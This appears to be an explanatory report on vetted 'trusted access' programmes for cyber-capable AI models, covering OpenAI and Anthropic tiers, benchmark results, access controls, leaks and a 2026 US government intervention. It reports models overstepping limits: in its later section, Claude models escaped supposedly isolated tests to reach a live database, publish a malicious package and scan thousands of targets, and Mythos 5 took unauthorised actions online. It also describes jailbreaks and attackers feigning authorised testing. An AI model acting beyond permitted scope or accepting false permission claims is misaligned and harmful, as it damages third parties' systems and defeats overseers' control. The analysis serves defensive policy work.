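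Reduced refusals matter most in an emergency. Poireault (2026), in *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*, quoted Alex Goller of the security company Illumio, who said the responders to the July break-in at Hugging Face had been unable to use frontier models. Goller thought Blue fixed this problem. It does so only for organisations approved before a break-in, since a company under attack can't wait long for a vendor to review its application.

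### Switching a tier on

After approval, users see no change until an administrator allows particular staff or projects to use Daybreak and someone then turns it on for the work in hand. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the switch is off by default.

Programs that use the API can specify Blue, Red or standard safeguards with each request. If an approved project left the setting out, OpenAI's earlier models used the highest tier available to it, so a routine job with no security purpose could run with reduced refusals by accident. Starting with GPT-6.1 Terra, OpenAI treats a missing setting as a request for standard safeguards. This default is much safer, though a security team that forgets the setting will get some unnecessary refusals.

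A customer who selects Red while using Astra stays on Astra, with fewer refusals, and has to name GPT-5.6-Cyber separately to use it. The choice of model can also depend on where a customer buys access. For Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that offers models from several companies, OpenAI lists one model for each tier: GPT-5.6 Sol for Blue and GPT-5.6-Cyber for Red.

Some safeguards remain even under Red. OpenAI tells customers to report clearly defensive requests that it still blocks and to describe the task briefly. Neither tier includes zero data retention by default.

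### From GPT-5.4-Cyber to GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI's cyber-specialised models began mainly as more willing versions of its general models, and later gained more skill of their own.

GPT-5.4-Cyber, released in April, refused fewer legitimate security requests than an ordinary model. AlternativeTo's *OpenAI introduces GPT-5.4-Cyber, its response to Anthropic’s Mythos for cybersecurity* notes that it also added binary reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does from its compiled form. Defenders need this for malware and closed-source commercial software, because they don't have the source code for either.

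In May, OpenAI said it had trained the preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive, and did not expect it to beat GPT-5.5 on every cyber test. OpenAI recommended the general model to most teams and reserved the preview for specialised work that still ran into refusals. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) announced the full version in June, alongside tools for automating repairs from start to finish.

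OpenAI made GPT-5.6-Cyber by training Sol further to refuse less and to do some tasks better, particularly finding zero-days and combining several flaws into one exploit. The extra skill wasn't enough to raise its risk rating above High.

Riley reports that GPT-6 Cyber, released in November, is an Astra model, so it comes from a model that OpenAI had already rated Critical. This probably helps explain why Red customers need separate approval for it. OpenAI also trained it to stay within a researcher's limits.

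Those limits matter more as models refuse less, because a model that attacks on request has to keep track of which machines it may target, often over hours of work in which it chooses most of the steps itself. In August, OpenAI acknowledged that reduced safeguards add risk from misaligned models as well as from dishonest users. It strongly encouraged Daybreak customers using Codex to have an automated reviewer check any action that needs extra permissions before the agent takes it.

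It is hard to verify that training has taught a model to respect limits. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures in alignment tests of the general model doesn't establish that it is reliable in every setting. The same caution should apply to GPT-6 Cyber. A customer is therefore safer if the model also runs on an isolated machine that can't reach anything outside the agreed test.

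### Fable and Mythos

Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so Anthropic's customers don't choose between a general model and a specialised one.

All three tiers of the Cyber Verification Program include Mythos, so they must differ mainly in what the remaining safeguards block. The entry rules support this, since applicants for Specialized Access have to show what they can't do with Red Team Access.

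Anthropic's lowest tier includes its strongest cyber model, whereas OpenAI's lowest tier reduces refusals only on older general models. Anthropic's tier is not necessarily more generous overall, because a strong model with tight safeguards may refuse a job that a weaker model with loose ones would finish. No published test compares Defense Access with Blue on the same requests.

Anthropic also limits Mythos 5 by offering it inside Claude Security, where customers can't instruct it directly. Because this scanning tool accepts only one kind of request, it is easier to protect than a chat window, where users can ask for anything. It is also less useful to a team with an unusual problem.

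Because Mythos and Fable share a model, a test of Mythos shows roughly what an attacker could do with Fable after defeating its safeguards. A test of one of OpenAI's specialised cyber models is a weaker guide to the general model, because the two can differ in skill as well as in which requests they refuse.

### Willingness and skill

In August, OpenAI published a test of how often models in different tiers would respond to requests involving advanced work, such as getting past a login check, gaining higher privileges on a machine, and combining flaws into a longer attack. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% of the requests and GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3%. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Blue.

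Blue raised Sol's rate by only half a percentage point, so Sol's trained refusals accounted for almost all of the blocking on requests like these. Further training made a bigger difference, though it can also fall short. OpenAI built GPT-5.5-Cyber to be permissive, and it still left more than two in five requests incomplete.

In one of OpenAI's published examples, the request is for a program that gets past the protection on passwords stored on a Mac. GPT-5.6-Cyber agreed to write it. GPT-5.5-Cyber refused, as did Sol, both with and without Blue.

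OpenAI chose requests from the most sensitive security work, which it doesn't expect Blue to cover, so these figures don't measure how useful Blue is for other tasks. Blue may remove many refusals in code review or malware analysis, where the outer classifiers do more of the blocking.

The 95.0% figure measures how often GPT-5.6-Cyber accepts requests for advanced attacks, not how often those attacks succeed. The model can accept a request and still write an exploit that doesn't work. Someone who stole a Red account could expect it to accept requests at roughly the same rate, unless OpenAI's monitoring or remaining safeguards stopped them.

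A different test, ExploitGym, measures skill. It gives an agent a known flaw and checks whether the agent can produce an exploit that runs code of its choosing on a practice machine. The reported scores are 48.5% for GPT-6 Cyber and 32.1% for GPT-5.6-Cyber, a large improvement, though the newer model still failed about half of the tasks. Much of the gain may come from Astra, which was already far stronger than GPT-5.6 Sol, rather than from the specialised training.

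Earlier ExploitGym scores aren't comparable with these, because OpenAI had moved to a new version of the test by August. GPT-5.6-Cyber beat GPT-5.5-Cyber on that version, even though its score was lower than the 39.5% that Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* reported for GPT-5.5-Cyber in June.

The June scores are still useful for comparing models. On ExploitGym, GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 39.5% and the general GPT-5.5 scored 25.95%. On CyberGym, which asks models to reproduce known flaws in open-source software, GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 85.6%, Mythos 5 83.8% and GPT-5.5 81.8%. The gap between the public model and the two restricted ones was very small on CyberGym but much wider on ExploitGym, which tests the harder job of building exploits. Refusals may account for some of the wider gap, because a refused task counts as a failure.

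Specialised training doesn't improve every skill. Poireault wrote that GPT-5.6-Cyber outperformed OpenAI's other models at every task, but OpenAI's own results were mixed:

- GPT-5.6-Cyber did better than Sol on ExploitGym and at finding new flaws and judging how serious they were.
- Sol did better at finding flaws in a software project and writing them up. OpenAI thinks this was because the specialised model sometimes wrote shorter, less detailed reports.
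- Sol with Blue also did best on ExploitBench, where an agent has to develop a flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine into a full exploit, with more defences switched on and less information than in ExploitGym. It used fewer tokens, the pieces of text by which vendors usually charge. The gap narrowed when OpenAI doubled the number of turns each agent could take from 300 to 600.

So a team that mostly finds and reports flaws may be worse off with GPT-5.6-Cyber than with Sol, even without counting the extra vetting. The specialised model also tends to reason for longer, which uses more tokens. OpenAI recommends Blue as the starting point for most security teams.

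### One bug report, from tier to tier

Suppose a small company makes booking software for clinics. A clinic reports that its server crashes whenever a patient uploads a certain form, and attaches the form. The company's engineers need to find the fault, decide whether it is a security flaw, fix it, and prove that the fix works.

This is how far OpenAI's models would probably take them:

| Step | Standard use | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
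|---|---|---|---|
| Find the fault in the company's code | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge how serious it is | In part | Yes | Yes |
| Demonstrate the flaw on an isolated copy | Probably refused | Yes | Yes |
| Write a patch | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Check that the demonstration fails after the patch | No demonstration to run | Yes | Yes |
| Try the attack on a live server | Refused | Probably refused | Yes, with permission |

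The engineers can do a lot with standard access. OpenAI lists code review and patching among the ordinary uses of its general models. The model can trace the crash to its cause and suggest a fix. The engineers can then upload the clinic's form again to check whether the server still crashes.

That test shows only that this form no longer causes a crash. The engineers need a working demonstration of the flaw to find out whether an intruder could have used it to read patients' records, or whether a slightly different form would get past the patch. In OpenAI's May example, the public version of GPT-5.5 refused to write such a demonstration. With standard access, the engineers are therefore left with a patch they have only partly checked.

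Blue access should be enough for the engineers to produce a verified patch. OpenAI lists both triage (sorting flaws by how serious they are) and patch validation among its uses, and in the May example the vetted GPT-5.5 wrote the demonstration that the public version had refused to write. The engineers can run the demonstration on an isolated copy of the server, apply the patch and run it again. They should use GPT-6 Sol or an earlier supported model, because Blue approval gives them no access beyond the standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra.

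The job the clinic asked for is now finished, but the company might also want to know whether the clinic's live server, with its particular settings, was open to the attack. In May, OpenAI tried this kind of request, asking GPT-5.5 with vetted access to run a demonstration against a website. The model declined and offered instead to help check which of the user's own systems might be exposed, without attacking them.

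Red is for that last step. Given the same request, GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote the live test and checked it on a deliberately vulnerable practice server. With Red, the company could also ask whether an intruder might combine the upload flaw with others to take over the whole server. It would first need explicit permission from the clinic, which owns the server. GPT-6 Cyber might do the work better, but it would add little to the repair, because the engineers have already patched and tested the flaw.

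Anthropic divides the same job somewhat differently across its products. The public Fable 5.2 has the strongest model's general abilities, but its cyber safeguards might block the engineers' request for a demonstration. Claude Security won't write an exploit, so the engineers would have to verify its suggested patch another way. Defense Access is probably enough for a company checking and repairing its own code. Testing the clinic's live server would require Red Team Access, and Specialized Access is for work that the Red Team tier blocks.

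Red access does not authorise the company to test a competitor's server, and OpenAI's rules forbid it. But in OpenAI's May example, GPT-5.5-Cyber built the test from a request that contained only an instruction and a web address, with nothing to show who owned the site. A model given such a request can't tell whether a clinic has agreed to a test. Goller made a related point about Daybreak in August, arguing that customers contain an agent by controlling which systems it can reach, and that this control sits in their own infrastructure rather than in the model.

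## Keeping access in the right hands

A vendor vets an organisation once, but people, programs and agents at that organisation use the model every day. Suppose the company that makes booking software for clinics gets Daybreak Red in June. By December, the company has changed in ways that the reviewer who approved it didn't know about in June. Two of its approved engineers have left and a contractor has joined. An agent now tests each new version of the software overnight, using an access key that one of the departed engineers created.

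### Five assumptions

Vetted access keeps a model from attackers only while five assumptions hold for every member. The member is who it says it is, its staff are honest, its credentials (the passwords and keys that prove who is asking) are safe, it has permission to test its targets, and it doesn't pass its access on. OpenAI has controls for each:

| Assumption | OpenAI's main controls | What they stop | What they leave open |
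|---|---|---|---|
| The member is who it says it is | Identity checks on individuals and organisations | Invented companies and false names | Stolen identities, and real companies with bad intentions |
| Its staff are honest | Access off by default, with administrators choosing the users | Use by staff who don't need the model | A dishonest person among the chosen users |
| Its credentials are safe | Physical security keys for individuals, single sign-on for Red, a list of permitted network addresses for GPT-6 Cyber | Most use of stolen passwords, and of stolen keys from a thief's own computer | An intruder already inside the member's network |
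| It has permission to test its targets | Usage rules and legal attestations | Misunderstandings about what the rules allow | False claims of permission |
| It doesn't pass access on | A ban on resale and customer-facing use, and approved internal projects only | Open resale, and public traffic reaching the model by mistake | Quiet sharing |

### Checking who the member is

OpenAI uses an outside company, Persona, to confirm that an applicant is a real business. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, Persona emails the contact named on the application form, and OpenAI then checks eligibility and suitability itself. A criminal would find it hard to get a fake security firm through this process.

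Criminals can also use other people's real identities. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes a group that tricked people into completing genuine identity checks online and then took over their verified sessions. The group also stockpiled verified accounts at exchanges and marketplaces. These services weren't cyber programmes, but a programme that relies on similar checks has a similar weakness.

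Vendors also make mistakes. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process, removed access from the individual Blue accounts involved, and invited their owners to reapply.

A strong professional record doesn't prove that an applicant can be trusted either. One attacker in Anthropic's September report claimed to have collected bug bounties (payments for reporting flaws) of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the attacker had also broken into and extorted. Anthropic accepts public credit for finding a flaw as evidence from security firms. Such credit shows that an applicant is skilled, but it is weak evidence of honesty.

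### Choosing who can use the model

OpenAI leaves Daybreak off after approval, so an administrator has to decide who needs it. In ChatGPT and Codex, the owner of the company's workspace turns it on for chosen roles. Companies that use the API divide their work into projects, each with its own keys, and only an owner of the whole API organisation can enable Daybreak for a project.

OpenAI doesn't allow Daybreak on an account's default project. This is a sensible precaution, because a company may have used that project's keys in ordinary software, and those keys shouldn't give access to a less restricted model.

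The booking company might turn Red on for three engineers and leave its other 40 staff with standard safeguards. An attacker then has fewer people to trick or bribe. But access controls won't catch a dishonest engineer among the three, who will pass every login check and could request an exploit during a normal day's work and take a copy home. A colleague or the vendor's monitoring might notice.

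### Protecting logins and keys

OpenAI requires individual members to have a physical FIDO2 security key, a small device that stores a secret code. When the owner signs in, the website sends a new challenge and the device answers it using that code. The answer works only for the website's real address, so a fake login page can't collect an answer that works on the real site.

In August, OpenAI announced that it would require these devices from 1 September, and existing individual users had until 1 October to comply. A passkey stored on a phone or in a password manager doesn't count. Many such passkeys can sync to other devices, whereas the secret on a qualifying key can't leave it. OpenAI also requests signed information from the device about its model, and it currently rejects two models by name.

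OpenAI turns off the weaker ways into these accounts too, including passwords, text-message codes and ordinary email recovery. A member who has lost every device can use a saved recovery key, but must then wait 48 hours. Support staff can't bypass the process, which protects against a thief who calls and pretends to be locked out. But a member who loses both the devices and the recovery keys may lose the account permanently. Removing the last qualifying device can also end a member's Daybreak approval, and the member then has to verify their identity again and reapply, with no guarantee of success.

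A security key protects the sign-in. Afterwards, the computer holds a session token, a temporary pass that saves the user from signing in again for every request. A thief with a working token may not need the security key. Anthropic found criminals using malicious software to collect these tokens from victims' computers.

OpenAI requires organisations with Red to enforce single sign-on, so staff reach the model through their employer's own login system. When an engineer leaves, the employer can close one account and cut off access to everything connected to it. But the login's security depends on the employer, and OpenAI's onboarding guide doesn't list physical security keys among the requirements for organisations.

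Single sign-on also does little to control access by programs, which identify themselves with an API key, a long string of characters that anyone who copies it can usually use. The departed engineer's key at the booking company might keep working for months if nobody replaces it.

Attackers look for such keys. Anthropic's September report describes criminals who used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, and a politically motivated hacker who ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. The thief gets computing power at someone else's expense, and the activity appears to come from the key's owner. If the owner is a security company with permission to request exploits, the thief's requests may look much like the company's normal work. Vendors keep traces partly so they can tell the two apart.

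Agents can leak keys even when no person makes a mistake at the time. One criminal group tricked an AI company's automated testing system into handing over its keys, including those for several AI providers.

For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI's API by default accepts requests only from network addresses on the member's list, so a stolen key won't work from another network. The list protects less well against an intruder who has taken over a computer inside the company, since its requests come from a permitted address. OpenAI's guide mentions the list only for GPT-6 Cyber, so a stolen key for GPT-5.6-Cyber may be easier to use.

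### Proving permission to test

OpenAI's members may test only systems they own, operate or have explicit permission to test. They must also accept a Cyber Abuse Policy that forbids exceeding what the owner agreed to.

A vendor can rarely check whether the owner of a system has permitted a particular test. Permission is usually a private agreement between the owner and the tester, which may name the machines, the dates and the methods. Someone with the authority to approve the test has to sign it. The vendor receives a prompt, perhaps with a copy of the agreement attached. The model can't reliably tell a genuine agreement from a forged one, and it can't phone the owner to check. The tester may also have promised the client to keep the test secret, even from the vendor.

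A target's address often doesn't show whose system it is. Private networks reuse the same internal addresses, so 192.168.1.10 could be a server in a clinic or a bank. Public websites are easier to check, because a vendor could ask for proof of control, such as a code posted on the site. But control of a site doesn't always mean permission to test it. A clinic may rent its server from a hosting company with its own rules about testing, and an agreement that covered the server in March may have expired by April.

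Attackers have already falsely claimed to have permission. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic described an operation that it attributed, with high confidence, to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. They told Claude that it was working for a legitimate security firm on defensive tests, and they broke into a few of their targets. Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days, it investigated and banned accounts as it identified them.

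Claude Code was an ordinary product, so this wasn't a failure of vetted access. Vetting would probably have made the operation harder, because the group would have needed a convincing company as well as its story. But vetted members make the same claims whenever they start on a new target, and the vendor still has to take most of them on trust.

The rules and attestations help mainly after something goes wrong. The vendor knows who made the promise, can end that member's access, and may have grounds for legal action. This should deter an established testing firm with a reputation to lose, but it would do much less to deter a foreign intelligence service using a front company.

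### Passing access on

OpenAI forbids members from reselling Daybreak, building it into products for customers or relaying outsiders' requests to it. Without this rule, one approved company could give thousands of unvetted people access. Members must also keep Daybreak in projects used only for their own security work, so that a public-facing app doesn't accidentally send its traffic to a less restricted model.

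The rule is awkward for firms that sell penetration tests. OpenAI lets members test a client's system with permission, but its onboarding guide excludes "externally offered security services" from internal use. These firms may therefore need OpenAI's separate partner programme. Axios named Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks among the companies that could put the models into security products and managed services. When a partner sells such a product, OpenAI depends partly on that partner to notice if a customer is an attacker.

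A contract cannot prevent approved users from quietly sharing their access. An approved engineer could run a request for a friend at another company, and the login, project and network address would all look right. Results are even harder to control than access. Penetration testers are supposed to show clients how an attack works, so they will often share a working exploit for a good reason.

### The leak of Mythos Preview

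*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that a handful of outsiders in a private online chat got into the restricted model Mythos Preview on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced it. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group was reportedly still using the model two weeks later, though not for cyberattacks.

According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, the group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration and said it acted out of curiosity. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the access extended beyond one outside supplier's systems or affected Anthropic's core systems.

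The access came through a company that worked for Anthropic, so stricter vetting of Glasswing's members probably wouldn't have prevented it. A vendor needs to control its contractors' and testers' access as carefully as its customers'.

The damage was less than if someone had stolen the model itself, because a vendor can cut off people using a model on its servers once it finds them, but it can't take back a stolen copy. Even so, two weeks is a long time to have access to a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws overnight.

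David Lindner, Contrast Security's chief information security officer, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people probably had access across the member companies. He also concluded that China must already have got in. The leak makes this more plausible, since a well-funded state could presumably do what a group of hobbyists did. But the leak isn't evidence that China got in, and Lindner offered none.

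Anthropic's September report is more reassuring, though it covers only notable cases that the company detected. In those cases, Anthropic found no misuse of its Fable or Mythos models except one instance of illicit distillation, which is training another model on a model's answers without permission. The report also describes groups trying to reach restricted models through AI suppliers, evaluators and trusted-access programmes. One group tried more than a dozen routes to an unreleased Claude model, all of which failed.

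### How the risk grows with membership

Lindner argued that each new member makes a leak more likely. To illustrate this with an invented figure, suppose each member has a 0.2% chance of leaking access in a given year, independently of the other members.

Each member then has a 99.8% chance of getting through the year without a leak. For a programme with *n* members, the chance of no leaks is 0.998ⁿ, so the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.998ⁿ.

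| Members | Chance of at least one leak in a year | Average number of leaks a year |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9.5% | 0.1 |
| 200 | 33% | 0.4 |
| 2,000 | 98% | 4 |

OpenAI's programme has already reached the largest of these sizes, and in April OpenAI was planning to admit thousands of individuals as well. But a leak from a member with only Blue would usually expose much less than a leak from Glasswing.

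A vendor that wants to expand from 50 members to 200, as Glasswing did, without raising the total risk has to cut each member's risk from 0.2% to 0.05%. One way is to limit the number of users. If a member's risk comes equally from 100 employees, turning the model on for only 25 of them reduces it to about 0.05%.

The sum's main weakness is that it assumes members leak independently. In practice, many of them use the same software and suppliers. In one case in Anthropic's September report, criminals broke into a single software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. AI vendors have such suppliers too. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes AI agents reaching Anthropic's business systems through third-party software.

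Attackers also reuse methods that work. After finding one such method, the group seeking an unreleased Claude model tried versions of it against about 30 AI companies in roughly four days.

If each member's risk stays at 0.2%, shared weaknesses make a year with at least one leak less likely than the table shows, but a year with many leaks more likely. In the extreme case, 200 members all depend on one supplier and leak only when it does. The chance of any leak in a year is then just 0.2%, but all 200 members leak together, so the average is still 0.4 leaks a year.

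A vendor can close one leaking account and carry on, but if 200 leaked at once, it might have to suspend the whole programme. Honest defenders would then lose the model just as attackers were using it. Vendors therefore have good reason to ask which suppliers their members share, as well as how secure each member is. The calculation also leaves out a vendor's own contractors, the source of the April leak.

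### Whether an approved company is ready

Even if access never leaks, an honest member can do harm by using the model carelessly. Kale (2026) argues in *The waitlist is not the control* that a vendor's approval doesn't make a business ready for a powerful cyber model. Vetting mostly checks whether a company is trustworthy. Safe use also depends on whether the company's test machines are really cut off from other systems, who is watching the agent, and whether that person can stop it.

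Some very experienced organisations have failed to control access. In July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had got into the real systems of three organisations during tests that were supposed to be isolated. *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that one model reached a live database, another published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded, and a third scanned about 9,000 targets.

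Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed its models' internet access to a misconfigured test environment at an outside company. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and identified four tests in which its models had reached the open internet. The same company had built all four tests, according to Stan's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (2026). In a separate test, AISI gave Mythos 5 internet access on purpose, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online.

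These cases don't show how often an ordinary member would have such an accident. The testers had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, whereas approved customers normally keep some of them. Anthropic also attributed the incidents partly to the models' behaviour, which a customer can contain but not correct. Still, the cases support Kale's argument. Anthropic and its partner were about as well qualified as any member could be, yet they mistook a connected system for an isolated one, and a regional water company could easily do the same.

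Vendors check some parts of readiness. Anthropic asks Red Team applicants to confirm that someone approves each test, and OpenAI verifies an organisation's security setup before it can use GPT-6 Cyber. But a company with secure logins and a careful approval process can still connect its test server to the wrong network.

OpenAI advises its customers to run security work away from sensitive live systems and the open internet, to test regularly whether the isolation holds, and to set out which systems and actions they allow. It also suggests starting with a small job, such as one code repository, and naming who will run it and who will review it. Most of this is guidance rather than a condition of access, so a customer could probably ignore it for some time before anyone at OpenAI knew.

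The booking company could prepare in a few days. It would copy its server to a machine with no route to the internet, then confirm this by trying to reach an outside address from that machine. It would use a firewall to block every system outside the agreed test. It would also replace the departed engineer's key and put one person in charge of stopping the agent. It would need somewhere secure to keep the list of flaws, and enough engineers to fix them.

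Requiring all of this before admission would delay help to the organisations that need it most, such as a hospital that could be attacked while it is still building a test laboratory. Matching the work to what each member can do safely makes more sense. A company can have a model read its source code almost immediately, because this doesn't involve attacking anything. The company can run exploits once it has a properly isolated copy of its systems, and move on to live systems after it has experience with both kinds of work.

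Some members will need practical help to get that far. In early December, OpenAI and Amazon Web Services announced a joint team of engineers to work directly with customers and up to $25 million in cloud credits for cybersecurity in critical services, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6.2 Cyber，瞄准网络安全市场* (2026). The credits could pay for isolated test machines, but a small water company would still need someone to check the model's findings and make the repairs.

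## When a government decides who gets access

At first, AI companies chose the members of their own programmes, even when they consulted officials. In June 2026, the US government took over some of these decisions. It cut off access to two Anthropic models already in use, then restored access to one of them for organisations on an official list. It also asked OpenAI to hold back a model that was ready to launch.

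### The executive order of 2 June

On 2 June, President Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that gave the government a way to examine the strongest models early. According to Tech Policy Press, some officials had earlier compared the planned system to an "FDA for AI", referring to the US agency that approves new medicines. The system Trump chose is much weaker. The order says that nothing in its section on model releases authorises a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model.

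Agencies instead had 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers, which would work like this:

1. A developer asks whether its model's cyber capabilities are strong enough for the framework to cover it. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using a threshold from classified tests.
2. The developer gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
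3. The developer and the government together select the trusted partners who will get the model early.

The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, so a full review delays vetted defenders as well as the public. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days. The delay does little harm if attackers have no comparable AI, but it shortens the defenders' head start if they do.

Trump's order also gave the Department of Homeland Security 30 days to help operators of critical infrastructure, such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, get access to AI tools for cyber defence, including covered models where appropriate. But the government first intervened ten days after the order, before the framework for reviewing models existed.

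### How Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. On 12 June, it received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. The requirement covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own employees. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company didn't comply, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026).

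Lutnick's order did not bar Americans from using the models, but it took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check each user's nationality. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) announced that the company was therefore disabling both models for everyone. The order didn't affect Anthropic's other models, so Glasswing members who still had the older Mythos Preview could presumably keep using it.

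The government acted after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's main backers and a Glasswing partner. The researchers had found a way to jailbreak Fable 5, meaning to get past its safeguards with unusual prompts.

On 26 June, Lutnick wrote again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to the organisations listed in an annex to the letter, or to their foreign employees. The controls still applied to all other organisations, and to Fable 5. Lutnick could change the list at any time. Anthropic described the approved organisations as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure.

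Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that the letter cited Anthropic's commitments to look for and report security risks, to work with the government on how it releases models, and to disclose malicious use. He kept the right to bring the controls back if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

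Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 took longer to reach members abroad, even though Anthropic no longer needed a licence. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) said the company was still working with the government to extend access to more American and international Glasswing partners, but gave no date. On 9 July, Quartz (2026) reported that Mythos 5 was still available only to a narrow set of American organisations.

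### GPT-5.6 and its approved customers

Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, had asked but not ordered OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at first. A source told Axios that the government made the request because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

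OpenAI complied the next day, giving the GPT-5.6 models, including Sol, to about 20 customers. Accounts differ on how much control the government had over the list. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) states only that the company had told the government which partners were participating. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reported that only customers approved by the administration could use Sol. Both accounts would be right if OpenAI proposed the names and officials approved them.

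OpenAI objected to making this the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from cyber defenders and foreign partners, among others. The company agreed to it this time because it thought this was the surest way to a broad release within weeks. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, evaluated the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. The administration then approved a general release, which began on 9 July. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described a "collaborative back and forth" in which officials raised concerns and OpenAI resolved them.

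OpenAI may not have felt free to refuse. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the company must have noticed what happened to Anthropic. This seems likely, although Axios' source said OpenAI began working with the administration on the release before Anthropic's models went offline.

This is who could use the models:

| Period in 2026 | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
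|---|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | Selected Glasswing partners | Everyone | Not yet released |
| 12–26 June | No customers | No customers | Not yet released |
| 26–30 June | US organisations on the government's list | No customers | About 20 approved customers |
| 1–8 July | A narrow set of US organisations | Everyone | About 20 approved customers |
| From 9 July | At first, still a narrow set of US organisations | Everyone | Everyone |

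### The legal power

Lutnick's first letter was an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The government can therefore act in a day, without first publishing a general rule. US law also treats sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the country as a "deemed export", which is how an export rule could reach Anthropic's own staff in California.

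Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that covers new technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that something will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

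The firm found the action novel in several ways. The department appeared to treat the model itself as controlled technology, whereas an earlier rule had covered only a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and can be copied. It also treated remote use as an export, although it had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software of this kind was not an export. A customer in Toronto who sends Fable a question gets an answer but no copy of the model. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers thought it lacked that power. Finally, the regulation on military intelligence names particular countries, but Lutnick applied the licence requirement to foreigners from every country.

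An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's authority. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter to Lutnick published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo, also questioned this new use of export controls. Lutnick ended the restrictions without giving up the claimed power, so other vendors can't rule out the government using it on them.

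Neither side publicly cited a comparable legal basis for OpenAI's restriction. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that appointees were deciding "company by company" who got the newest model, with no law or oversight. An informal request can be quicker and more flexible than an order, but it gives a company much less to challenge in court.

### Whether the danger justified the action

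The government's case rests on the fact that Fable without its safeguards is essentially Mythos, which a foreign intelligence service could use against American networks. The administration says Anthropic didn't respond seriously to Amazon's concerns. Baran reports that NSA reviewers were also worried.

Amazon's jailbreak was far more limited. By prompting Fable in a particular way, the researchers got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. When Anthropic gave other models the same tasks, several less capable ones, including GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tested could write the exploit demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, older model.

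Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief now at the AI security company Corridor, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research. He told reporters that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" believed the action had any factual basis. More than 100 security researchers also objected publicly that the ban was delaying legitimate defensive work.

Stamos's criticism is a strong argument against the claim that this jailbreak created a new danger, but a weaker one against the broader claim that the models could be dangerous in the wrong hands. Mayer Brown criticised the legal reasoning but thought that the models' reported offensive abilities gave a factual basis to the government's worry about foreign intelligence services. Anthropic itself had said that someone would probably eventually find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities.

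A short suspension while officials found out how far the jailbreak went would therefore have been easier to defend than one that lasted more than two weeks. But Anthropic's tests are not neutral evidence, because the company wanted its products back. The government never published its own assessment, though CAISI's researchers did test Fable's old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extremely strong.

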